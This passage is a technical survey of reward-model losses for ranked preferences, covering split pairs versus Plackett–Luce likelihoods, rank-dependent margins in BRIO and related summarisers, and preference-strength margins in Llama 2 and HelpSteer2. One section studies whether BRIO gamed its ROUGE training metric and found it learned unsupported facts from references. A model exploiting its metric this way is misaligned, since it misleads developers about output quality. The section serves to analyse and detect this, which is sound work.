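Near-duplicates violate this assumption. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, the answers "dog" and "cat" get equal scores. Adding "feline" with the same score lowers the model's probability for "dog" from a half to a third, even though half of people still prefer dogs.

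The same effect can reverse the order of learned scores. Suppose that 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another, and that everyone picks a favourite from three answers, two of them of the more popular kind. Those two split the vote and get 30% each, while the third gets 40%. The third answer's fitted score is then log(4/3), or 0.29, higher than that of either popular answer. With only one answer of each kind, its score would have been 0.41 lower than the popular answer's.

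Xu and colleagues tested this with a small language model as the scorer and a single prompt asking whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators and chose its own answers about 70% of the time. After training on 800 choices between one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the scorer predicted about 70% of the test choices correctly. After training on 800 choices among one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%, because it now gave higher scores to the GPT-3.5 answers.

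Improving the policy makes this bias worse. Suppose 80% of a policy's outputs are of the popular kind and labellers pick the best of four. Under the simplified conditions of a theorem by Xu and colleagues, the scores favour the unpopular kind if fewer than about 66% of people prefer the popular one.

Full rankings produce a bias in the opposite direction from the single choices above. If the same people rank all three answers and always put the two similar ones next to each other, the Plackett–Luce fit places the odd one out, which is less popular, 0.69 below the others. The order is right, but the gap is larger than the pairwise 0.41. People who prefer the similar answers pass over the odd one out twice, and this enters the likelihood as two pieces of evidence, although it reflects a single opinion. The odd one out therefore gets the highest score only if more than 5/9 of people prefer it.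 The threshold is 1/3 with single choices and 1/2, the correct value, when rankings are split into pairs. Candidates from the same policy often resemble each other, so this bias is a point in favour of splitting.

Splitting rankings into pairs can still give the less preferred of two candidates a higher score when a third candidate is truly different. If every pair has the same number of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit orders candidates by their average win rate. Suppose 55% of people prefer B to R, but R beats a third option, G, 95% of the time, while B beats G only 60% of the time. R then averages 70% and B 57.5%, so R gets the higher score. A simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) produced a reversal of this kind. With two options, training on synthetic preferences gave a policy that almost always chose the majority's favourite. With a third option added, the policy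 almost always chose the other of the original two.

Neither method can represent intransitive judgements, which can arise when rankings are combined even though no single ranking contains a cycle. If three readers rank three summaries in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. By symmetry, both losses are lowest when all three scores are equal, so the scorer predicts an even split on pairs where the readers divide two to one. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) proposes a more general approach that can train language models with other models of choice, including ones based on ranks rather than on a numerical value for each candidate.

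### Does the full likelihood beat split pairs?

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two ways of fitting the same rankings. They assumed that people rank according to the Plackett–Luce model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, both methods converge to the true weights as the data grow, but the full likelihood has a smaller variance in the limit. Their error bound for finite samples is worse for the full likelihood because it grows with the length of the ranking, but they think this is because their proof is loose. In simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger with nine candidates than with four.

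A trained language model satisfies neither assumption exactly. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) report that split pairs performed better in their experiments, even though their theory also assumes the Plackett–Luce model. Their algorithm chooses which candidates people should rank, and with split pairs this choice takes less computation because the algorithm no longer has to average over possible rankings.

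The *LiPO* experiments of 2024 compared the losses on language models. Liu and colleagues trained policies directly, using the change in an output's log-probability as its score, so the results are only indirect evidence about separate reward models. For each prompt, a policy with 770 million parameters produced eight responses, and a larger model compared every pair to supply the labels. A third model, PaLM 2, then judged how often the trained policy's output beat a reference text:

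| Loss | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| ListNet | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Pairwise hinge | 67.2% | 42.1% |
| Pairwise logistic | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| ListMLE | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LambdaLoss | 68.3% | 47.9% |

Fitting the full Plackett–Luce likelihood did not improve on the logistic loss on split pairs. LambdaLoss did better, clearly on dialogue but within the margin of error on summaries. However, it is also a weighted sum over pairs, and it uses the size of the labels, which the logistic loss and ListMLE ignore. Human raters who compared the last three policies in the table chose the LambdaLoss summaries 40% of the time, compared with 19% for the logistic loss and 16% for ListMLE. The order was the same on summaries with an 11-billion-parameter policy, but the gaps were under two percentage points.

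Liu and colleagues also trained on human rankings of three responses each. The model trained with LambdaLoss won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference, compared with 25.5% for the logistic loss and 23.5% for ListMLE. With only 155 test prompts, LambdaLoss's lead over the logistic loss is a difference of two or three prompts.

The most direct recent test comes from robotics. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. At each round of training, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) received four sets of images and ranked each set by progress on the task. The researchers then fitted a reward model to the rankings, either with the full likelihood or with split pairs. They ran every setting five times and measured success over 20 attempts per run. The table gives the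 average success rates, with the full likelihood first in each cell:

| Images per ranking | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% / 83% | 40% / 44% | 22% / 36% |
| 4 | 86% / 84% | 48% / 52% | 41% / 45% |
| 5 | 81% / 89% | 54% / 47% | 26% / 7% |

Split pairs did better in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 54%, against 52% for the full likelihood. None of the nine differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The largest, on the button task with five images, had a p-value of 0.045 before correction and 0.405 after. Five runs per setting are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either method.

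Katkuri and colleagues also trained reward models on four ordinary pairs per round, which gave success rates of 89% on the drawer, 39% on the door and 38% on the button. The best full-likelihood result was higher on the door and the button but lower on the drawer. This comparison favours the listwise method, because its best result came from three ranking lengths and was chosen after the results were known. When the arm trained on the simulator's own reward, it succeeded 100% of the time on the door and 88% on the button, so replacing the learned rewards with the simulator's improved success far more than any choice between these losses did.

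### Cheaper annotation

Collecting rankings can save effort even if the full likelihood offers no benefit. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), on a driving task and a simulated lunar landing, learning from a full ranking worked significantly better than learning from only the top choice. Ranking three options was as informative as choosing the best of five. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves that ranking the top m candidates can reduce the number of queries by a factor of m, compared with naming only the winner. The proof splits the rankings into pairs, so the saving doesn't require the full likelihood.

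Lee and colleagues give a similar guarantee for longer rankings, where earlier analyses had found no benefit from length. Their bound on the loss of reward shrinks with the square root of the number of candidates, so for the same number of queries, ranking eight candidates instead of two halves the bound. But the bound counts a ranking of eight as one query, and a person needs much longer to rank eight essays than to compare two. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that longer rankings place an extra burden on annotators, and Zhu and colleagues cite advice to compare no more than seven options at once.

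Fatigue isn't a concern when a model does the ranking, and one call can rank several images. Katkuri and colleagues tried using a single ranking of three images per round for the drawer task, which took 182 calls over the whole run. The average success rate was 49% when they used the full likelihood of the ranking and 55% when they split it into pairs, and both methods failed completely in at least one of the five runs. Using four separate pairs per round took 728 calls and reached 89%.

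## Margins that grow with the distance in rank

With a constant margin of 1, summary A has to score at least 1 higher than B, the next best, and at least 1 higher than D, which names the wrong bridge. A rank-dependent margin demands a larger lead when two candidates are further apart in the ranking. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, used the best-known version to train models that write summaries. If the candidates S_1, S_2, … run from best to worst and f(S) is a candidate's score, the loss adds up

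max(0, f(S_j) − f(S_i) + (j − i)λ)

over every pair in which S_i ranks above S_j. The developer chooses λ, a positive number. Neighbours need a lead of λ and candidates two places apart need 2λ, so with λ = 1, A has to lead D by 3.

### Origins in summarisation

Two years before BRIO, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2020) used the same margin in *Extractive Summarization as Text Matching*. Their system, MatchSum, builds a summary from an article's own sentences. One of their datasets was CNN/DailyMail, a standard set of news articles with bullet-point highlights as reference summaries. For each of these articles, MatchSum kept five promising sentences and made a candidate from every choice of two or three of them, giving 20 candidates. They ranked the candidates by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference, while the scorer rated each candidate by the similarity between its embedding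 and the article's. They justified the margin by the intuition that a pair with a larger gap in rank should have a larger margin.

*SimCLS* (Liu and Liu, 2021) credited the margin to Zhong and colleagues and applied it to summaries written in new words. The language model BART wrote 16 candidates for each article, and a separate scorer chose one. On CNN/DailyMail, this raised ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words, from 44.39 to 46.67 out of 100. Choosing at random would have given 43.98, and always choosing the best candidate would have given 54.36, so the scorer achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. The results hardly depended on λ, which Liu and Liu fixed at 0.01.

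The idea of using larger margins for more serious mistakes predates MatchSum, the earliest of these three systems. In 2004, Taskar, Guestrin and Koller published max-margin Markov networks, a method for labelling sequences. It requires the correct labelling to outscore each alternative by a margin that grows with the number of wrong labels in the alternative.

### The same scores satisfy both margins

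Exactly the same scores satisfy a constant margin λ and the margin (j − i)λ, so the larger margins for distant pairs impose no extra requirement on the scorer.

The same scores have zero loss under the constant margin and the rank-dependent margins. If the loss is zero under the constant margin, each candidate leads the next by at least λ. The lead of S_i over S_j is the sum of the j − i leads between neighbours from S_i down to S_j, so it is at least (j − i)λ, which meets the rank-dependent margin. Conversely, (j − i)λ is at least λ, so scores that meet the rank-dependent margins also meet the constant one.

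With λ = 1, scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four bridge summaries give zero loss under both margins, and so do scores of 10, 5, 2 and 0. Both margins set a minimum lead but don't require equal gaps between scores.

The proof holds only if the loss includes every pair of neighbours. If a developer trains on a random sample of pairs and the only one from this ranking is A over D, the constant margin requires a lead of 1 and the rank-dependent margin requires a lead of 3. Only the rank-dependent margin then gives the scorer the information that two other candidates ranked between A and D.

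### While the ranking is not yet fitted

When the loss does include every pair, the choice of margin matters only until the scores fit the ranking, or if they never can. The running example, with scores of 2.0 for A, 1.8 for B, 1.9 for C and 0.5 for D, is at the unfitted stage. With λ = 1 the losses are:

| Pair | Lead | Loss with constant margin | Rank-dependent margin | Loss with rank-dependent margin |
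|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| A over C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.9 |
| A over D | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B over C | −0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B over D | 1.3 | 0 | 2 | 0.7 |
| C over D | 1.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The total loss rises from 2.8 to 6.0, and the number of active pairs from three to five. The pushes on A, B, C and D change from +2, 0, −2 and 0 to +3, +1, −2 and −2. D goes down, although it is already last, because it is still too close to A and B. Adding 0.1 times each push to the scores gives 2.3, 1.9, 1.7 and 0.3.

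Every active pair still pushes with a strength of 1, so a margin of 3 keeps A over D active for longer but doesn't make it count three times as much as A over B. This can speed up training considerably. Suppose all four summaries start with equal scores that can move freely. All six pairs are active at first, so both losses push identically. After two steps, each moving a score by 0.1 times its net push, A leads D by 1.2, and that pair is no longer active under the constant margin. Other distant pairs soon become inactive too, leaving only neighbouring pairs, which push B and C both up and down. Training takes 13 steps to reach zero loss with the constant margin and 5 with the rank-dependent margin. Both end with scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The saving in a real scorer would be different, because its scores share parameters and common optimisers rescale the pushes.

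An implementation can also give distant pairs extra weight. *BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025) presents a variant of BRIO whose code averages the loss over all pairs at the same distance in rank, then adds up the averages. With four candidates ranked A to D, there are three pairs of neighbours but only one pair three ranks apart, so A over D counts three times as much as A over B. With 16 candidates, the most distant pair counts 15 times as much as a pair of neighbours. This weight is separate from the margin and doesn't change which scores reach zero loss.

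### When the scores cannot fit the ranking

If a scorer's range is limited, the margins may not fit within it. SimCLS scores candidates by cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1. With sixteen candidates and λ = 0.01, the highest and lowest scores need to differ by only 0.15, but with λ above about 0.13 they would need to differ by more than 2, the full width of the range.

If the range is too small, the two margins no longer favour the same scores. Suppose that the scorer can only give the bridge summaries scores between 0 and 1, and that λ is 0.5, which needs a spread of 1.5:

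| Scores of A, B, C and D | Loss with constant margin | Loss with rank-dependent margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The lowest possible loss is 0.5 with the constant margin and 1.5 with the rank-dependent margin. Even spacing reaches the minimum only for the constant margin. Putting A and B together at the top and C and D together at the bottom reaches it only for the rank-dependent margin, and discards the order within each group. A developer who wants to distinguish the best candidate from the second best should therefore keep λ small enough for all the margins to fit.

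BRIO's scores have no lower limit, but its scorer still ended up far from fitting the rankings. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.18 between the trained model's scores and ROUGE-1 on 16 of its own candidates per test article, up from 0.05 for BART on its own candidates. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The fit may have been closer on the training articles, but many pairs probably stayed active throughout training, so the choice of margin would have continued to matter.

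### The assumption of equal steps

Suppose a metric rates the quality of the four bridge summaries at 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.10. The first three are almost equally good, and D is much worse. With λ = 1, the rank-dependent margin requires A to outscore B by at least 1 for a quality difference of 0.01, and C to outscore D by at least 1 for a difference of 0.38. The scorer can put D further down, but it can't put A and B less than 1 apart to reflect their similar quality. A constant margin has the same problem because it accepts exactly the same scores.

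The margin for a pair can instead be proportional to the difference in quality, λ(q_i − q_j), where q is the metric's value. With λ set to 7.5, A must still lead D by 3, but A has to lead B by only 0.075, B has to lead C by 0.075, and C has to lead D by 2.85. The margin between any two candidates is the sum of the margins between the neighbours that separate them, so scores that meet the margin for every neighbouring pair meet it for all pairs.

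With the current scores, the total loss is 4.8, and the three pairs that include D contribute 95% of it, compared with 37% under the rank-dependent margin. The pushes become +2 for A, +2 for B, −1 for C and −3 for D, so training mainly separates D from the rest. B and C are still in the wrong order, but that pair now adds only 0.175 to the loss.

Lee and colleagues included both margins in BRIDO and said the one based on metric differences has higher resolution. Their best model on each of their two datasets used that margin. But they chose it in a search that also varied the number of candidates, λ and the weight of the ranking loss, so the result is only weak evidence for the margin.

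Ties are the extreme case of unequal steps. Sul and Choi (2023), in *Balancing Lexical and Semantic Quality in Abstractive Summarization*, generated sets of 16 candidates and found different summaries with the same average ROUGE score in 46% of the sets for CNN/DailyMail and 73% for XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The margin (j − i)λ still requires the model to score one of the tied summaries higher than the other. The problem may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a set counts even if only one of its 120 pairs is tied.

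Sul and Choi therefore used the difference in ROUGE as the margin. A tie then has a margin of zero, which reduces the penalty but doesn't always remove it. One of the two tied summaries is still placed first arbitrarily, and the scorer is penalised if it scores the other one higher. With this ranking loss alone, their scorer reached 46.64 on ROUGE-1, almost the same as the 46.67 that SimCLS reached with the rank-dependent margin. Their full system scored 89.67 on BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words rather than their spelling, against 89.03 for BRIO's scorer. But the full system also had a second loss aimed at meaning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the margin alone.

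This kind of margin needs a metric that gives each output a value as well as a rank. When people rank the outputs, a developer has to ask them separately how strong each preference is.

### One model as writer and scorer

MatchSum and SimCLS train a scorer to choose among finished candidates. BRIO instead uses the model that writes the summaries to score them too. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability. BRIO's score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, divided by a power of the summary's length so that long summaries aren't penalised merely for having more tokens.

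The margin then corresponds to a ratio between the probabilities of two summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, Liu and colleagues divided the log-probability by the square of the length and set λ to 0.001. For two summaries of 60 tokens, a lead of 0.001 makes the better one about 37 times as probable as the next-ranked one. The 15 steps from the best of 16 candidates to the worst multiply to a factor of more than 10^23. On XSum they divided by the length to the power 0.6 and set λ to 0.1. Although this λ is 100 times larger, one step between summaries of 25 tokens is only a factor of 2.

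The candidates came from beam search, a procedure that extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. Liu and colleagues used a version that encourages variety, generated 16 candidates per article and ordered them by ROUGE. They then trained BART, or the similar model PEGASUS, to give better candidates higher probabilities.

The ranking loss alone can spoil the model as a writer. It depends only on differences between scores, so a model can satisfy it by making every candidate less probable, as long as the worse ones lose more. The lost probability goes to other texts, and nobody has checked whether those are any good. BRIO therefore adds the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards the model for giving a high probability to each token of the reference summary. On CNN/DailyMail, the weight of the ranking loss relative to the cross-entropy loss made a large difference:

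| Weight of the ranking loss | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (BART) | 44.29 |
| 1 | 46.01 |
| 10 | 47.22 |
| 100 | 47.78 |
| 1,000 | 46.83 |

A model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries, but it reached 47.28 when choosing among BART's candidates, which was higher than the separate scorer in SimCLS. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to using the same kind of model for writing and scoring.

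Training also made BRIO's probabilities a better guide to ROUGE. Given two candidates for an article, the original BART gave the better one a higher probability 54.8% of the time, barely above chance, while BRIO did so 79.6% of the time. The test was fairly easy, because it paired each article's best and worst candidates, which averaged 54 and 33 on ROUGE-1. The improvement also showed in beam search. Widening the search from 4 partial texts to 100 lowered BART's ROUGE-1 from 44.29 to 42.79, because it brought in poor candidates to which BART gave high probabilities. The same change raised BRIO's ROUGE-1 from 47.78 to 48.23.

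*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) adapted BRIO's loss to train chatbots and removed the margin, because results were good without it and tuning λ took time. The loss then acts only on pairs in the wrong order. Equal scores would make it zero, but RRHF also has a cross-entropy term, which keeps raising the probability of the best response. People who compared its responses with those of a model trained by reinforcement learning preferred RRHF 27% of the time and the other model 25% of the time, with the rest tied. The method can therefore work without a margin, though a well-chosen one might have helped.

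Yuan and colleagues also found that weights of 10 or 100 on the ranking loss made their model worse, whereas BRIO did best at 100. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment* (2023) attributes this to the hinge loss, which lowers the worse output's score at full strength whenever a pair is in the wrong order, even if that output is quite good. The paper proposes limiting how far scores can fall, and predicts that the best weight will vary from task to task.

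### Whether BRIO exploited its metric

A model trained on rankings by ROUGE might learn to raise ROUGE without writing better summaries. To check for this, Liu and colleagues trained a second model on rankings by BERTScore. The model trained on ROUGE improved in rescaled BERTScore from 27.38 to 32.11, and the model trained on BERTScore improved in ROUGE-1 from 44.29 to 47.53. They conclude that the gains didn't come from weaknesses of either metric.

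The test makes tricks specific to one metric, such as repeating exact words from the reference, less likely. But both metrics compare a summary with the same reference, so a fault in the references would raise both scores. The highlights used as references in CNN/DailyMail were written to accompany the article rather than replace it, and some contain facts that the article leaves out.

Lee and colleagues found signs that BRIO had learned from this. QAFactEval, an automatic test, turns the facts in a summary into questions and checks whether the article gives the same answers. On CNN/DailyMail, BART scored 80.6%, BRIO 65.9% and the references 48.6%. The order was the same on XSum, with smaller differences. QAFactEval favours summaries that copy from the article, which BART does more than BRIO, so part of the drop from BART to BRIO may be harmless. When GPT-4 rated factual consistency instead,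 BRIO came out slightly ahead of the original models. BRIDO orders candidates partly by their ROUGE overlap with one another, on the theory that an invented fact will usually appear in only a few of them. This raised GPT-4's rating on CNN/DailyMail from BRIO's 4.45 out of 5 to 4.62, while ROUGE-1 fell from 47.74 to 46.65.

BRIO did badly with readers, who were the more important test. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared it with GPT-3, which was told only to summarise the article in a given number of sentences, and with T0, a smaller model that also follows instructions. The study used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from 2022, so that none of the models could have seen them in training. Three people chose the best and worst summaries of each article, using their own idea of a good summary.

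Human judges clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries, both three-sentence summaries of CNN articles and single-sentence ones of BBC articles. Yet GPT-3 scored about 7 points lower than earlier leading models on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference summary. Researchers had generally trusted differences of 5 points or more to reflect human preferences.

BRIO's summaries of CNN articles copied heavily and were full of names and figures, like the highlights it was trained on. On BBC articles, about 30% of its outputs were so poor that the researchers replaced them before the comparison. This was partly because the XSum dataset uses each article's first sentence as the summary and only the rest as the input, whereas a real user would supply the whole article.

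The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking loss, because GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and BART about 400 million, and the readers didn't see summaries from BART without BRIO's training. They might well have preferred BRIO's summaries to BART's. But BRIO's lead on ROUGE didn't predict whether they would prefer its summaries to GPT-3's.

### Uses since 2025

Researchers have continued to use the loss where a program can order the candidates. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment*, trained a small language model to translate English sentences into formal logic. No correct translations were available, but a theorem prover could check whether the translated conclusion followed from the translated premises. A translation earned one point for every working proof it was part of, and −1 if its syntax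 was invalid. They ranked each sentence's translations by these points, trained the model with BRIO's margin and a cross-entropy term, then generated new translations and repeated the process, for five rounds in total.

On a set of science questions, the prover could confirm 32.8% of arguments using some combination of 16 translations per sentence, up from 15.4%. Using only the model's top translation of each sentence, it could confirm 7.4%, up from 5.6%. The model had become much better at producing a working translation among its 16 outputs, but only slightly better at ranking it first. Margins based on rank also don't reflect the size of the gaps in points. If three translations earn 40, 2 and 1 points, the margin between the first two is the same as between the last two.

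Rank-dependent margins are also vulnerable to unstable rankings. *SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026) used BRIO's loss to train BART on summaries from nine large language models. When a language model ranked the summaries five times, with the summaries always presented in the same order, agreement between the runs was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Shuffling the summaries first reduced agreement to 0.03. Much of the apparent ranking therefore came from the order of presentation. If a candidate moves up ten places by accident, its required margin over the candidates already below it grows by 10λ.

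Wang and colleagues instead split each summary into single facts and gave more credit for facts that many of the summaries included. This raised agreement between runs to 0.85. A model trained on these rankings scored 44.8 on ROUGE-1 for CNN/DailyMail, compared with 43.8 for one trained on the language model's rankings and 43.2 for one trained on rankings by ROUGE. A model trained without a ranking loss also scored 43.8. On XSum, training with the best ranking beat training without a ranking loss by only 0.1. When the model had such good summaries to imitate, the ranking loss helped much less than it did in 2022.

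Equal steps are also used in reinforcement learning, where they set the actual difference between rewards, not just a minimum. *RRC* (2026) describes computing rewards by comparing a policy's responses with one another, so the difference between two rewards depends on how many more comparisons one response wins. If the comparisons produce a consistent ranking, the reward falls by the same amount with each place. The paper argues that differences in reward should be proportional to differences in quality, and that counting wins approximates this. For qualities of 0.50, 0.49, 0.48 and 0.10, a perfectly accurate judge gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, which hides how bad the last response is. Over repeated comparisons, a judge who makes mistakes on close calls would reflect these differences better, because the first three responses would share their wins more evenly.

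In some problems, the distance in rank can be measured in real units. Lee, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Order Learning*, trained a model to estimate ages from photographs, so a difference of 20 ranks is 20 years. They replaced margins with weights that grow with the square of the difference, because a pair stops contributing to training once it has met its margin. Their loss arranges embeddings rather than scores. On a standard face dataset, the average error was 1.96 years, compared with 2.17 for an earlier method based on margins.

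## Margins set by how strongly one output is preferred

A reader who ranks the bridge summaries A, B, C, D can also rate A as slightly better than B and C as significantly better than D. Such ratings record how much better each summary is than the next, which a margin based on rank does not reflect.

Meta collected ratings of preference strength for the chatbot described in *Llama 2* (2023). Its annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better, a label that also covered being unsure. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA asked three to five annotators whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other.

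The NVIDIA annotators often disagreed about how strongly they preferred one output. Their agreement was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest ratings for each pair, averaged them, and dropped pairs whose ratings were widely spread or averaged close to zero. Agreement rose to 0.88, although keeping only the closest ratings would raise agreement automatically.

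Developers can also grade each output separately and use the difference between the grades as the strength of the preference. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, grades of 5 and 2 give a strength of 3. This method gives pairs with equal grades a strength of zero, even when annotators prefer one output. In the NVIDIA data, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness grades. According to the textbook, most developers discard the strength and keep only the winner.

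### Margin, loss weight and soft label

If d is the lead of the better output, s_better − s_worse, the main ways to use a strength rating are:

| Method | Loss | Values, from weakest to strongest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Strength margin | −log σ(d − m) | m = 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Loss weight | −w log σ(d) | w = 1, 2, 3 |
| Soft label | −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d) | p = 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 |

Meta used the margin and also tried values one third as large. Wang and colleagues introduced the weight. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) credits the soft label to a 2024 report on Apple's language models. The soft label has the same form as the fractional label Z in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, but the developer chooses the fraction for each rating.

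The names can mislead. Wang and colleagues describe their weight as a margin term moved outside the logarithm, and Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, call the same loss a scaled margin. A weight doesn't ask for any particular lead, though, and the gradients are quite different. For a pair with the strongest rating, the push on the two scores is:

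| Lead | Plain logistic | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 | Soft label of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.007 | −0.05 |

The weight triples the gradient regardless of the preferred output's lead in score. The margin hardly changes the gradient on a pair that is badly out of order, but multiplies it by up to e³, or about 20, on a pair that is already well separated. The margin gives a larger gradient than the weight once the lead exceeds about 0.85. The soft label starts to pull the scores together once the lead exceeds 2.94, the log-odds of 95%.

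In the earlier example of a single pair trained from equal scores, the lead after 1,000 steps was 5.3 with the plain loss. It is 6.4 with a weight of 3 and 8.3 with a margin of 3, so the weight adds about log 3 and the margin adds about 3. In both cases the lead keeps growing, whereas with the soft label it settles at 2.94.

A constant margin m in the logistic loss does not ensure a minimum gap, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a way to do so. The hinge loss ensures one when it reaches zero, but the logistic loss has no such cut-off. It is only slightly higher for a gap just below m than for one just above it, so training can leave many pairs short of the margin if widening their gaps would raise the loss on other pairs.

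Wang and colleagues prefer the weight to the margin because it penalises serious mistakes more and correct predictions less. For a pair with the strongest rating, a lead of −3 gives a loss of 9.1 with the weight and 6.0 with the margin. A lead of 1, which is in the right order, gives 0.9 with the weight and 2.1 with the margin. They worry that the margin's high loss on correctly ordered pairs could move the model away from correct predictions. The gradient from a pair can only widen that pair's lead, so any harm would have to come through parameters shared with other pairs.

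### What a margin does to the log-odds

When 75% of raters prefer B to C, the best lead under the plain logistic loss is the log-odds, 1.10. Now suppose that the developer applies a margin of 1 to whichever output won. The average loss becomes

−0.75 log σ(d − 1) − 0.25 log σ(−d − 1)

and its derivative is zero when 0.75 σ(1 − d) = 0.25 σ(1 + d). The solution is a lead of about 1.78. Anyone who read that as log-odds would conclude that 86% of raters prefer B.

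No fixed correction recovers the true figure, because the effect of a margin depends on how many raters prefer B. The same margin raises the best lead from 0.20 to 0.37 if 55% of raters prefer B, and from 2.94 to 3.90 if 95% do. A developer who used one margin throughout could still recover the true figure from the formula. With strength margins this isn't possible for new outputs, because nobody has rated them, so the margin that would have applied is unknown.

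With a constant margin, the probabilities that B wins and that C wins also add up to less than 1. The margin matches Rao and Kupper's model of ties, which at a lead of 1.78 predicts that B wins 69% of the time, C wins 6% and they tie 26%. Neither Meta nor NVIDIA let annotators declare a plain tie, so the model assigns about a quarter of the probability to an outcome that can't happen.

A loss weight leaves the best lead at 1.10 as long as every vote on the pair has the same weight. The methods give different results when one side's preference is stronger than the other's. Suppose the 75% who prefer B find it only slightly better, while the 25% who prefer C find it much better. With weights of 1 and 3, one strong preference counts as much as three slight ones, so the two sides cancel out and the best lead is zero. With soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 it is 0.30, and with margins of 1 and 3 it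 is 1.71. The strength of the minority's preference has almost no effect when margins are used, because the gradient from votes for C is already close to its maximum when B is ahead.

### Effects on ranking accuracy

Meta tested both sets of margins on its scorer for helpfulness. The table gives ranking accuracy in per cent, by how the annotators had rated the pair:

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
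|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Up to 1 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Up to 3 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The gain is half a percentage point overall and 1.6 points on the clearest pairs, which Meta considered the most important for improving the chatbot. The larger margins made the reward model slightly worse on the closest pairs. They also split its scores into two clusters, one high and one low, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the reward distribution.

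A year later Meta dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. One possible reason is that the contradictory judgements in a large dataset already give the plain loss some information about how strongly one output is preferred.

The NVIDIA dataset was much smaller, with 6,766 training pairs against Meta's 1.4 million comparisons. Wang and colleagues used it to train scorers from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They started either from the ordinary language model or from a scorer that they had already trained to predict helpfulness grades. RewardBench scores were:

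| Starting point | Plain logistic | Strength margin | Loss weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scorer | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The helpfulness scorer already had a score of 93.0, and only the weighted loss improved it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weight also protects against labelling errors, which are more common when the preference is slight. But they chose each model's learning rate and stopping point by its RewardBench score, and picking the best of several runs can easily produce differences of a few tenths of a point.

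### Learning the boundaries between ratings

All of these methods require the developer to guess the margins, because the data don't determine whether "significantly better" should mean a margin of 3 or of 1. Afsharrad and colleagues instead use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, to learn the boundaries between ratings together with the scores.

On a seven-point scale from much worse to much better, with "equal" in the middle, six thresholds divide the possible leads into seven ranges, one for each rating. The lead d is now the first output's score minus the second's, so it can be negative. The probability that the rating falls below a threshold ζ is σ(ζ − d). The probability of any one rating is therefore σ(ζ − d) at the top of its range minus σ(ζ − d) at the bottom.

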